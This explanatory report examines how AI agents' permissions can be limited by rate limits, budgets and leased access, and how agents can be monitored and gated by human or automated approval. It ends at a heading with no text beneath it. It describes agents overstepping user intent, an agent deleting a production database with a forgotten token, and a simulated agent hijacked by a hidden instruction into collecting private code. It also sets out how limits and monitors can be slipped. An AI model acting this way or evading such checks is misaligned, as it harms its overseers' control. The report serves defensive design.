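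Perez examined 1,213 incidents in the public AI Incident Database and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Systems that acted with some independence were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. But two-thirds of the 120 incidents with these more independent systems involved physical harm, and many concerned vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about software agents with access to a database. Perez also notes that people are less likely to report a harmful action that someone stopped in time. The database may therefore omit successful interventions for the same reason it omits safe tasks.

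Counts also depend on how a collection defines an agent and how quickly it adds new cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched two public collections and found 950 candidates, but excluded 255 after checking them, some because no real agent was involved. The entry for Yue's inbox in the AI Incident Database (2026) is dated February, but its editors created it in June. A faster source can be less precise. For example, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that the agent ignored Yue's commands, but leaves out the lost instruction that Yue blamed.

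Companies that run large systems are better placed to compare agents with people. Amazon says it has reviewed its operational failures through the same internal process for more than two decades, and it told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its public statement doesn't include how many changes people and AI tools each made, or how many of each went wrong.

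## Can a permission be written as a rate or a budget?

An agent that handles account closures has to delete customer records, so the support company can't protect those records by taking the permission away. It can limit the permission instead, so that "delete" in the access matrix might become "delete, at most 20 at once and two a minute after that". To enforce this limit, the system must remember how much of the permission the agent has already used, which it didn't need to do when it only checked the matrix for "delete".

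### How a token bucket works

A common way to apply a rate limit is an algorithm called the token bucket. Its tokens are simple counters and have nothing to do with login tokens. Suppose the company's bucket holds up to 20 counters and gains one every 30 seconds:

1. The bucket starts full.
2. When the agent asks to delete a record, the system adds the counters that have built up since the last request, up to the maximum of 20.
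3. If the bucket contains at least one counter, the system removes one and allows the deletion.
4. If the bucket is empty, the system refuses the request or makes it wait.

An agent that requests 20 deletions a second empties the bucket in the first second. After that, it can delete only one record every 30 seconds, however many requests it sends. In the 15 minutes the company takes to notice a wrong instruction, the agent deletes 50 records (20 from the full bucket and 30 from the refill) instead of 18,000. The number of actions in any period can't exceed the bucket's capacity plus the refill rate times the length of the period.

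A simple hourly count allows larger bursts. If the company allows 120 deletions an hour and resets the count on the hour, an agent can make 120 at 9:59 and another 120 at 10:00. The bucket has the same average rate but never allows more than 22 deletions in a minute.

The refill rate here matches the worker's normal speed, but tempo also depends on working hours and the number of agents. An agent running around the clock can delete about 2,900 records a day, compared with the worker's 840, and twenty agents with a bucket each can delete 58,000. If the twenty share one bucket, the total falls back to 2,900, and an additional limit of 840 a day removes the advantage of long hours. But the whole fleet can then delete no more records than one employee, which defeats much of the purpose of having it.

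### Four things to limit

The company could also limit the total number of actions, the money the agent spends, or the loss its actions are likely to cause. Suppose the agent can issue refunds and send email, and the company tries each kind of limit on its own:

| What the agent does | Two actions a minute | 100 actions a day | $1,000 in refunds a day | $1,000 in estimated losses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
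| 300 refunds of $2 within a minute | stops most | stops most | allows | allows |
| One refund of $5,000 | allows | allows | stops | stops |
| One email with 10,000 customers' records | allows | allows | allows | stops, at $1 a record |
| A $40 refund every hour | allows | allows | allows | allows |

None of the limits stops the hourly refunds, which add up to $28,800 in a 30-day month.

Only the limit on estimated losses stops the email, because each action uses up part of that limit according to the harm it might do. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, calculate this estimated loss as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. They admit that both numbers are estimates, but argue that every access rule is already a guess about the future. If nobody at the company had assigned an estimated loss to disclosures, however, the email would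 not have counted toward the limit and would have gone through.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes separate ceilings on six quantities instead of one overall price. The quantities include computing cost, the total damage an agent's actions could do, and the number of irreversible effects. A ceiling of zero irreversible effects would stop the email without anybody putting a price on a customer record, provided the system recognised the email as a disclosure.

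Limits are easiest to apply when the system knows the amount in advance. A refund request includes the amount, but nobody knows exactly how much computing a language model call will use until it ends. *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains that a computing budget can therefore stop the next call but not the current one.

### Whose limit is it?

The total spending that a $100 limit allows depends on whether it is counted per credential, per agent or per principal. Suppose a company, the principal, runs twenty agents that each hold five credentials. The agents can spend $10,000 in total if each credential has its own counter, $2,000 if each agent has one, and $100 if the whole company shares one.

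A budget in a credential may not limit total spending. *AIP* (2026) describes an identity protocol in which one agent can give another a credential that lets it spend up to 50 cents on a task. The service that checks the credential doesn't add up earlier purchases, because the protocol leaves that job to the software that runs the agents. Unless that software keeps a count, the agent could spend 50 cents repeatedly.

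The same problem arises when an agent passes part of a job to a helper. *Concordat* (2026), a software toolkit for agents, subtracts the helper's allowance from the agent's own, so an agent with $10 that gives a helper $4 has $6 left. This subtraction is easy to get wrong. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10 could give a helper −$5 and end up with $15.

*Agent libOS* (2026) instead counts each use against the budgets of both the agent that acts and every agent above it. The company can then set an overall limit and also stop one agent from using all of it.

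### Reserving before acting

Agents can still overspend a shared budget if two of them read the total at the same moment, as in the earlier example of two $800 payments from a $1,000 balance. *Token Budgets* tested this with agents that spend from a common allowance. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but never with three properly protected designs.

Checking the budget and reserving the money in one indivisible step is called atomic reservation. When the first payment goes through, its $800 moves from "reserved" to "spent". If it fails, the money becomes available again.

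Wei and Xiong state the resulting guarantee as a theorem. If a task has a budget *B* and every reservation is atomic, the task can never spend more than *B*, regardless of how many agents work on it, how often they retry or how their requests are timed. The proof relies on a condition that always holds:

reserved + spent ≤ *B*

Both amounts start at zero. The system accepts a reservation only if the sum stays within *B*, and a completed payment moves money from one amount to the other without changing the sum. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it.

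An agent that gets no reply may send the same payment again. Wei and Xiong give each intended payment a key that stays the same across retries, so the service can recognise a duplicate. If nobody can tell whether a payment went through, the ledger counts it as spent until someone finds out. Agent libOS similarly charges the largest possible amount when the outcome is unclear.

The theorem holds only if the ledger is available and the accounting is honest. If an agent can't reach the ledger, Wei and Xiong require the system to refuse the action, so a ledger failure stops all the work that depends on it. They note that the ledger can't prevent a service from acting after it has accepted a revocation. Their paper specifies a design but includes no measurements of one in use.

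Reservations also tie up money, because the system has to reserve enough for the worst case. The default method in *Token Budgets* reserves four to six times what a call to a language model turns out to cost. A company that spends $500 a day on such calls might have to set aside $3,000. Estimating each call's cost more precisely removes nearly all the excess but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call, which slows a fast agent considerably. Neither method gives a firm guarantee for models that reason at length before they answer, since providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover.

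Another problem with per-task budgets is that they don't limit total spending across tasks. If each task may spend $5,000 and an attacker gets the work split into 20 tasks, together they can spend $100,000 without any task exceeding its budget. Wei and Xiong add a second budget that belongs to the principal, here the company, and carries over from one task to the next. Each reservation must fit within both budgets, so the same proof shows that total spending stays within the principal's budget. If that budget is also $5,000, the 20 tasks together can spend at most $5,000.

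### When people had to pay for access

The first proposals for access budgets are more than twenty years old and aimed to make security rules less strict. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, criticised the country's system for classifying secrets. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year and to share information up to that level of risk. It argued that a government that accepted no risk would have to stop all its operations.

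JASON measured this risk in tokens. One token represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access required more tokens. The report compared "soft access", a single viewing on a secure terminal, with "hard access", a paper copy of the same document (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004). Parkinson and colleagues recount that people might receive new tokens each year and would have to ask a manager for more if they ran out.

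Cheng and colleagues turned the idea into a rule with two boundaries. The system allows any request whose estimated risk is below the soft boundary and refuses any request above the hard boundary. For a request between the two, it deducts the difference between the request's risk and the soft boundary from the employee's personal line of credit. With boundaries at 10 and 100 units, for example, a request with a risk of 30 would use 20 units of credit. The organisation could adjust an employee's credit based on the results of the risks they took.

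In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) proposed that employees buy and sell these units. They assumed that employees behave rationally and selfishly, and in their simulations a market produced more benefit for the risk taken than other ways of distributing the units, such as allocation by a central authority. *MarketNet*, a related design for computer systems, used prices and budgets to put an adjustable limit on an attacker's power.

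Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, access below the soft boundary uses none of the budget, so the budget doesn't limit how often employees use that access. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) deducts from the budget for every use of a permission, including permissions that belong to the employee's role. Employees can also use permissions outside their role, but these take more of the budget. Hospitals are a main example, because a refusal there can delay a patient's care. The paper cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of record accesses used an override meant for exceptions, too many for anyone to check. With a budget, a doctor could still open an unexpected record, but nobody could copy the whole database at once.

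Of these designs, Salim and colleagues' comes closest to what the support company needs, because the company's agents could do harm with permissions they properly hold.

Under these schemes, employees would have had to consider a price before opening a file, on top of their actual work. Parkinson and colleagues report that JASON wanted people to receive tokens with as little disruption as possible, and that the designers of budget-aware roles worried about the burden of budget decisions. Those designers also wondered whether employees would use up leftover budget before it expired, and found it hard to price every task. The prices were meant to influence employees through self-interest, because those who spent their budget quickly were more likely to be audited.

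An agent can compare prices for every request, which a person would find tiring. Its budget can refill every minute instead of every year, which leaves little reason to rush to spend what's left at the end of a period. Prices can also follow categories that platforms already use, such as read, write and administer. But the prospect of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the system has to enforce the budget rather than rely on the agent to save it. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would choose cheaper permissions when shown the prices.

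### Elastic least privilege

As described earlier, Parkinson and colleagues' own design, elastic least privilege, lends an agent extra permissions for a limited time and charges it by the minute. The owner decides in advance which permissions the agent can lease in this way, and the charge is:

cost per minute = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all borrowed permissions

- *w* is the permission's power, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
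- *h* makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1, and in the paper's example each earlier request adds 0.25, an addition that halves every 30 minutes.
- *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination.

The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent that has all three could read a malicious instruction and publish private files. The formula for *s* is 1 / (1 − the share of the combination already present), so *s* is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses the third, even if the agent has already returned the permissions that gave it the other two.

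Borrowing draws on a budget that works like a token bucket but drains with time instead of with each action. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and gains 5 a minute. The system grants a request only if the remaining budget could cover ten minutes at the new rate. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

These rules limit how much power an agent can hold, and for how long:

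power held × minutes ≤ budget at the start + refill + any extra units the owner approves

Starting from a full budget, an agent in the example can use at most 900 units in an hour, enough to borrow 15 read permissions or 5 write permissions for the whole hour. The actual number is lower because *s* and *h* increase the units each permission uses. The limit holds even if the agent ignores how many units permissions use, but only if every credential it can reach comes from this system. The agent could get around the limit with a forgotten token in an unrelated file, like the one the PocketOS agent found. Permissions that keep working for a while after revocation would also add to the total.

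Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulation of a coding agent whose owner has 48 private code repositories. They chose the numbers to make the system's behaviour visible and don't present the simulation as evidence that the design works in practice.

The agent first has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It borrows read access, which uses 1.5 units a minute, while it looks for the fault. After six minutes it adds write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and six minutes later it returns both permissions. The job uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

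Later, the agent summarises public messages about another project, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to collect the owner's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent requests read access to one private repository a minute:

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92 | First private repository; cost 3.5 units a minute |
| 96 | Agent tries to publish; system refuses because of the forbidden combination |
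| 99 | Eighth repository; cost now 49.3 units a minute |
| 100 | System doesn't grant the ninth and asks the owner |
| 110 | Budget runs out; agent loses access to all eight |
| 125 | Second attempt to publish; system refuses again |

With these settings, about 450 units remain at minute 100, but holding nine repositories for ten minutes would use about 590. The owner gets one message about 22 requested repositories, which is clearly odd for an agent that was supposed to summarise public messages. The budget limits how long the agent can hold the private code, while the ban on the forbidden combination prevents publication.

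This hijacked agent keeps its access to every repository it borrows, which uses more of its budget than stealing the code requires. The slow agent in the earlier example used little of its budget because it returned each permission after a minute, and a fast agent can do the same with shorter waits. If copying a repository takes two seconds, an agent with a full budget could copy all 48 in about a minute and a half, using roughly 33 units. The repeated requests would increase the number of units required, but not enough for the system to refuse any of them.

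Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule limits exposure rather than harm, and that a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend forbidding actions that can't be undone, or requiring approval for each one. Charging for each repository or record, as Salim and colleagues' design does, would also help, because the total wouldn't fall when the agent worked faster.

### What existing systems limit

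South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends that an administrator set an "operational envelope" for each agent, with limits on its spending, the data it can reach and how quickly it calls other services. In the paper's example, an agent that manages an advertising budget could respond to one instruction from an analyst by making hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and move money. The services that receive the calls would enforce the limits, so the agent couldn't exceed them by ignoring its instructions.

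Payment systems are moving in this direction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user asked for, and a cart mandate records approval of a particular purchase. The agent can create the cart mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the intent mandate. The conditions limit which purchases the agent can make, but South doesn't describe a running total across purchases. Whoever accepts the mandates would need to keep that total, as with AIP's 50-cent credentials.

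*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing spending caps, approved recipients and time limits as close to the agent's digital wallet as possible, so that they still apply if the software directing the agent misbehaves. Deciding how finely to divide such limits is harder, and *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and sell, calls it a design challenge.

Companies already have several ways to limit what an agent costs to run. *Token Budgets* lists budget actions in Amazon's Bedrock service, OpenAI's cap on the length of a single answer, and budgets in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models. Some tools react late, such as AgentGuard, which stops an agent after its spending has crossed a threshold, and the payment service ATXP, which rejects calls once the agent's wallet is empty.

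Limits on computing costs help prevent agents from overspending. *Token Budgets* documents 63 confirmed cases of this, and explains that one agent stuck in a retry loop can run up a bill of thousands of dollars before anyone notices. But these limits do little to protect customers' records, because an agent could delete all 100,000 with a short script that costs almost nothing to write.

Limits on what agents do to other systems are less developed in these sources. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes within a period, computing and spending. The budget for changes would slow the deletions without stopping the agent from reading. Concordat already counts tool calls and computing, but its software doesn't include model prices, so the application has to report dollar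 amounts. An early version also let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out.

### What gets past a limit

A single irreversible action, such as the call that deleted PocketOS's database, fits within any rate limit. A company could count such a call as more than the agent's whole budget, but this amounts to forbidding it.

Wei and Xiong handle such actions separately. An agent can have standing permission to read data and make reversible changes, but an irreversible action, such as a disclosure or a final payment, needs fresh approval from a person. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* goes further and forbids agents to delete anything in a production system. That rule would have protected PocketOS, but it wouldn't suit the support company, whose agents have to delete live records.

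An attacker can also divide a harmful action into small ones. This doesn't get around a budget that counts the total amount, and a budget for the principal covers actions spread over several tasks.

An agent that deletes records slowly enough to stay within the limit is harder to defend against. The token bucket described earlier would let it delete all 100,000 customer records in about 35 days. An extra limit of 2,000 a month would stretch this to more than four years, giving the company far longer to notice. The company could still lose up to 2,000 records each month until someone noticed.

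Attackers could also target the budget, using a hidden instruction to make an agent waste its allowance on pointless requests until its real work stops. Molloy and colleagues recognised a similar danger with people, who might hoard risk tokens and refuse to sell them. Parkinson and colleagues consider a drained budget a loss of availability, not a safety failure, and add that a budget running out during an unrelated task is a useful warning. In a hospital, though, an unavailable record can be a safety failure. Separate budgets for each kind of work reduce the problem, as they did in the irreversibility-budget simulation.

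A limit that is too tight stops useful work even without an attacker, and there is little guidance on how large a budget should be. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that research had focused more on how to add budgets to access control than on how large to make them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing different settings on records of past tasks. A good budget would rarely interrupt normal work but would run out early in an attack.

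Past tasks may not yield a single suitable limit. Suppose the support company usually closes 100 accounts a day but has a backlog of 10,000 twice a year. A daily limit of 10,000 would allow the backlog to be cleared in a day, but would also allow 10,000 mistaken deletions on any ordinary day. With a limit of 200, clearing the backlog would take at least 50 days.

The company could keep the limit at 200 and raise it only for the backlog. Elastic least privilege includes this kind of temporary increase. The increase covers only the permissions the owner has approved for that task, and it expires when their leases end. Somebody would have to approve it, but only twice a year.

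## Can monitoring or human approval keep pace with an agent?

A limit of 200 deletions a day still lets an agent delete the wrong 200 records. To catch those deletions, the support company could watch for unusual activity or ask a person to approve actions in advance. Companies already do both with employees, but an employee might perform 200 actions a day, while an agent might perform 50,000.

### How a behavioural baseline works

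Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the standard way to monitor users. A monitoring system records who did what, to which object and when. It uses these records to build a statistical profile of each user's normal activity, called a behavioural baseline, and compares new activity with that baseline.

One of Denning's tests uses the average and the standard deviation, which measures how much a number usually varies. Suppose the support worker reads an average of 200 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 30. A test set at four standard deviations raises an alarm when the daily count is below 80 or above 320. At most one day in 16 can fall outside that range, whatever the pattern of the data. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, about one day in 16,000 does, so the rate of false alarms depends heavily on how regular the work is.

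Newer tools keep many profiles at once. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes baselines for each user, role, device and context, along with comparisons between peers. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company with a baseline for every person, device, service and job. The software raises a signal when it sees a new combination, such as a person and a database they have never used, or a volume far from the average. It then combines the signals about one person or machine into a risk score:

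new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the signal)

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, raise the risk score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above the alarm threshold of 0.7. The score halves every six hours, so an agent that triggers one signal a day starts almost from zero each time.

### Why a person's baseline doesn't fit an agent

Bursts of activity that would be suspicious in a person can be normal for an agent. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where software and people post paid tasks. The busiest account using an interface for agents posted 20 tasks, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Posts sent by software came in bursts much more often than posts made on the website, although people may have been directing some of that software.

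The company could give its agent a separate baseline, but not if the agent uses the worker's login. Suppose the worker reads about 200 records every day, and on half the days an agent reads another 10,000 through the same login. The login's daily average becomes 5,200, with a standard deviation of about 5,000. The alarm threshold rises from 320 to 25,200, so on a day when the agent is idle, an intruder could read 25,000 records without triggering the alarm.

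Separating the two afterwards is difficult. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended monitoring agents as if they were human. That may work for spotting intruders, but the support company would still have its threshold of 25,200. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids the problem.

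Even an agent's own baseline can suddenly become outdated. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers noticed in March 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was following instructions and writing code differently, although the company had announced no update. The change was discovered through forum posts about a week after it began, and no monitoring system raised an alert. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, discarding the baseline and testing the agent again. But a company can do this only if it knows about the release, and it has to do without the agent during the suspension.

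Agents may also be easier to monitor than people in some ways. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that programmed objectives make them more predictable, though it is hard to tell legitimate adaptation from an attack. Yagubyan's consistency tests partly support the claim that agents are predictable, at least in which tools they choose. Predictable tool use wouldn't help much with the wrong instruction to delete "inactive" customers, because the agent would use its normal deletion tool and only the choice of records would be wrong.

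### Two false alarms a day or five hundred

Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 actions, and each takes five minutes to investigate:

| | Actions each per day | Total actions | False alarms | Time to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 200 | 20,000 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 100 agents | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 500 | 42 hours |

The detector is just as accurate with agents. If one action in a million is harmful and the detector catches every harmful one, about 1% of its alarms are real in both cases. But to keep false alarms about agents to two a day, it could wrongly flag only one in every 2.5 million actions.

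A baseline doesn't have to judge each action separately, so the company could check less often. If it compared each agent's total with the baseline once a day, it would make only 100 comparisons and, at the same error rate, raise a false alarm about every 100 days. But it might take a day to notice a problem. Checking more often would shorten this exposure window but, at a fixed error rate, would raise more false alarms. Checking every second would mean 8.64 million comparisons and 864 false alarms a day.

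In Canale's simulation, the company's systems produced 415,040 events a day. Behavioural baselines alone detected 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day, or one per 1,300 events, so the rate of one in 10,000 is optimistic by comparison. When analysts could tolerate only ten false alarms a day, the baselines detected 7% of attacks. Combining them with tuned rules and linking related accounts increased that share to 71%.

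Much of the improvement came from giving less weight to signals that occur often. A signal of 0.8 from a rule that fires ten times a day counts as 0.4, and one from a rule that fires 90 times a day counts as 0.08. With a fleet of agents, a rule that flags bursts would fire so often that it would count for almost nothing, so harmful bursts would go unnoticed too. Canale measured a similar effect with a rule that flags programs a device has never run before. When the company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

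Growth also made attacks harder to find. When the number of people and the amount of traffic both grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one method found with at most ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%, because more harmless activity could draw the analysts' attention away from each attack. Another method's false alarms rose only from 31 to 34 a day.

Language models can help sort the alarms, but they also discard real ones. The models Canale tested removed about 90% of false alarms, but they also removed every alarm for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The best complete system sent the riskiest alarms straight to analysts and let a model dismiss others only when its confidence was high. This system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% when the attacks were of types Canale hadn't used for tuning.

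These results are best cases because the simulated company recorded everything its detectors needed. On a real set of login records, Canale's systems found the planted attackers only once within the limit of ten false alarms. The simulation covered people and conventional services, but not fleets of AI agents.

### Detectors built for agents

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,264 runs of OpenClaw agents, using six models, on standard tool-use tasks. More than 9% of the runs that completed their task contained an anomaly, meaning a flaw in how the agent worked, such as ignoring an error or changing something before resolving an ambiguity. Checking only the results would have missed these anomalies.

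General-purpose models used as detectors flagged 42% to 50% of runs, although only 14.8% were anomalous. A smaller model trained on the dataset flagged 18.2% of runs and found 81% of the anomalies, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of normal runs. At that rate, the support company's 100 agents would trigger about 7,000 false alarms a day if each completed 1,000 tasks. The true rate may be lower because the dataset's labels contain errors. In a sample of 300 runs, the labels differed from human reviewers' final verdict 6.7% of the time.

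*Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports better scores, between 0.88 and 0.94 on a scale that combines missed anomalies and false alarms, but on artificial data in which half the runs were anomalous. On two outside benchmarks made up mostly of anomalous runs, the detector found 86% and 92% of anomalies. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for those benchmarks.

How many of a detector's alarms are correct depends heavily on the share of anomalies in the test. If a detector finds 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 7% of normal runs, 93% of its alarms are correct when half of all runs are anomalous, but only about 1% are correct when one run in 1,000 is anomalous.

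### When the alarm comes too late

Even a correct alarm can't undo a disclosure or a final payment. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that examines each step an agent takes and can stop the agent before the next one. This would limit the damage from a series of deletions, but the deletion of PocketOS's database took one step. A delayed response also gives a fast agent time to continue, as with the simulated circuit breaker that reacted after most of the buying was over.

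A check can prevent an irreversible effect only if it finishes before the action starts. The two commercial language models that Canale used to sort alarms took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alarm. At that speed, checking each of an agent's 50,000 daily actions beforehand would add 12.5 to 85 hours of waiting a day. The company therefore has to choose which actions to check, or use a much faster check for most of them.

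Continuous authorization is an attempt to withdraw authority while a task is still running. The system keeps reconsidering what the agent may do, instead of deciding once at the start. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a version in which the agent's owner sets the maximum authority, and current evidence determines how much of it the agent can use. One example involves a trading agent:

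1. The system approves an order and attaches the number of the current authority version, 41.
2. The order waits in a queue.
3. New evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the version number becomes 42.
4. Before the order goes out, a final checkpoint compares the two numbers and rejects it.

No rule changed in this example, so a system that reacts only to rule changes would have sent the order. The evidence could be a market disruption unlike anything in the agent's earlier tests.

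The system can also reduce an agent's authority without removing it, for example by lowering a limit, requiring human approval or allowing only recommendations. This makes false alarms less disruptive. If every false alarm stopped an agent, 500 a day would stop each of 100 agents five times a day on average. Temporarily lowering a limit instead would interrupt less work.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking whether revoking a task in a given system stops calls already in progress or only later ones. In Shajari's design, the answer depends on the final checkpoint. If there is a gap between the comparison and the trade, the limit can change in that time and the old order will still go out. The system also needs some evidence to react to. If no monitor or employee notices the mistaken deletion instruction, the version stays at 41 and every deletion goes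 ahead. Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in a single trading simulation.

### Asking a person first

Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of the agents' 5 million daily actions needs human approval, and each review takes 30 seconds. Those 5,000 reviews take about 42 person-hours a day, or seven hours each for six people. The agents also work at night, so either some reviewers do too or the requests wait until morning.

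*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said their organisation lets AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI uses their systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

When agents do ask for approval, people nearly always give it. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

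An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Anthropic had them work on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Someone who reviews a request every 30 seconds would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real developers. Anthropic also used the results to promote its automated alternative to human approval.

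Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how this kind of fatigue affects the best number of requests to send a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 50 requests. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When software sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 22% when the software sent only 72% of the actions, even though it wrongly approved some dangerous ones itself.

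Turan calls this a modelling result because it follows from the assumed reviewer fatigue. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but its testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early on. If real reviewers perform similarly, sending them fewer requests will help less than it does in the simulation.

A company can test its reviewers by adding requests it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Existing software may not help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026)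 found that none of the seven agent systems they could test limited a flood of approval requests within a run.

The size of the decision may matter as well as the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan to delete all inactive customers might make a reviewer stop and think, while a request to delete one unfamiliar customer looks routine. Reviewing a plan also takes one decision instead of thousands, though someone must still check that the agent follows it.

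### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce requests is to let users decide beforehand which kinds of action an agent may take. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

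One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Before starting, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
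|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the task. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

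It isn't clear why this group approved so many requests. People who chose "never" for an action weren't asked about it, so the remaining decisions came from participants who may have been more permissive. But this can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes the actions stopped by "never" rules. The difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated review did not.

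Setting the private-data rule to "never" would have prevented both actions it covered without hindering the task, since neither was necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Participants didn't know which actions would come up, and some may have wanted to be able to allow one later.

Nothing real was at stake in the study, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, though the original sample gave a similar result. The study involved only 18 actions, so it can't show how people would cope with thousands, but participants let through much of the overreach even at a manageable pace.

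Users of commercial agents face a similar trade-off between effort and control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to ask users for approval frequently or to rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust. None of the 21 proposed systems fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement.

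### Letting software approve

In Yan's study, the automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participant, so people still decided whether to allow each one. Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), can block an action itself. It allows routine operations, such as reading files, without a check. For the rest, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower check reasons only about the actions it flags.

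Anthropic tested a fast filter followed by a slower check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. At that rate, the system would block about 20,000 harmless actions a day in a fleet that performs 5 million. A person couldn't review that many, but the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and the system requests human review only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

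The automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but counted weak evidence as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

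### When both approvers are AI agents

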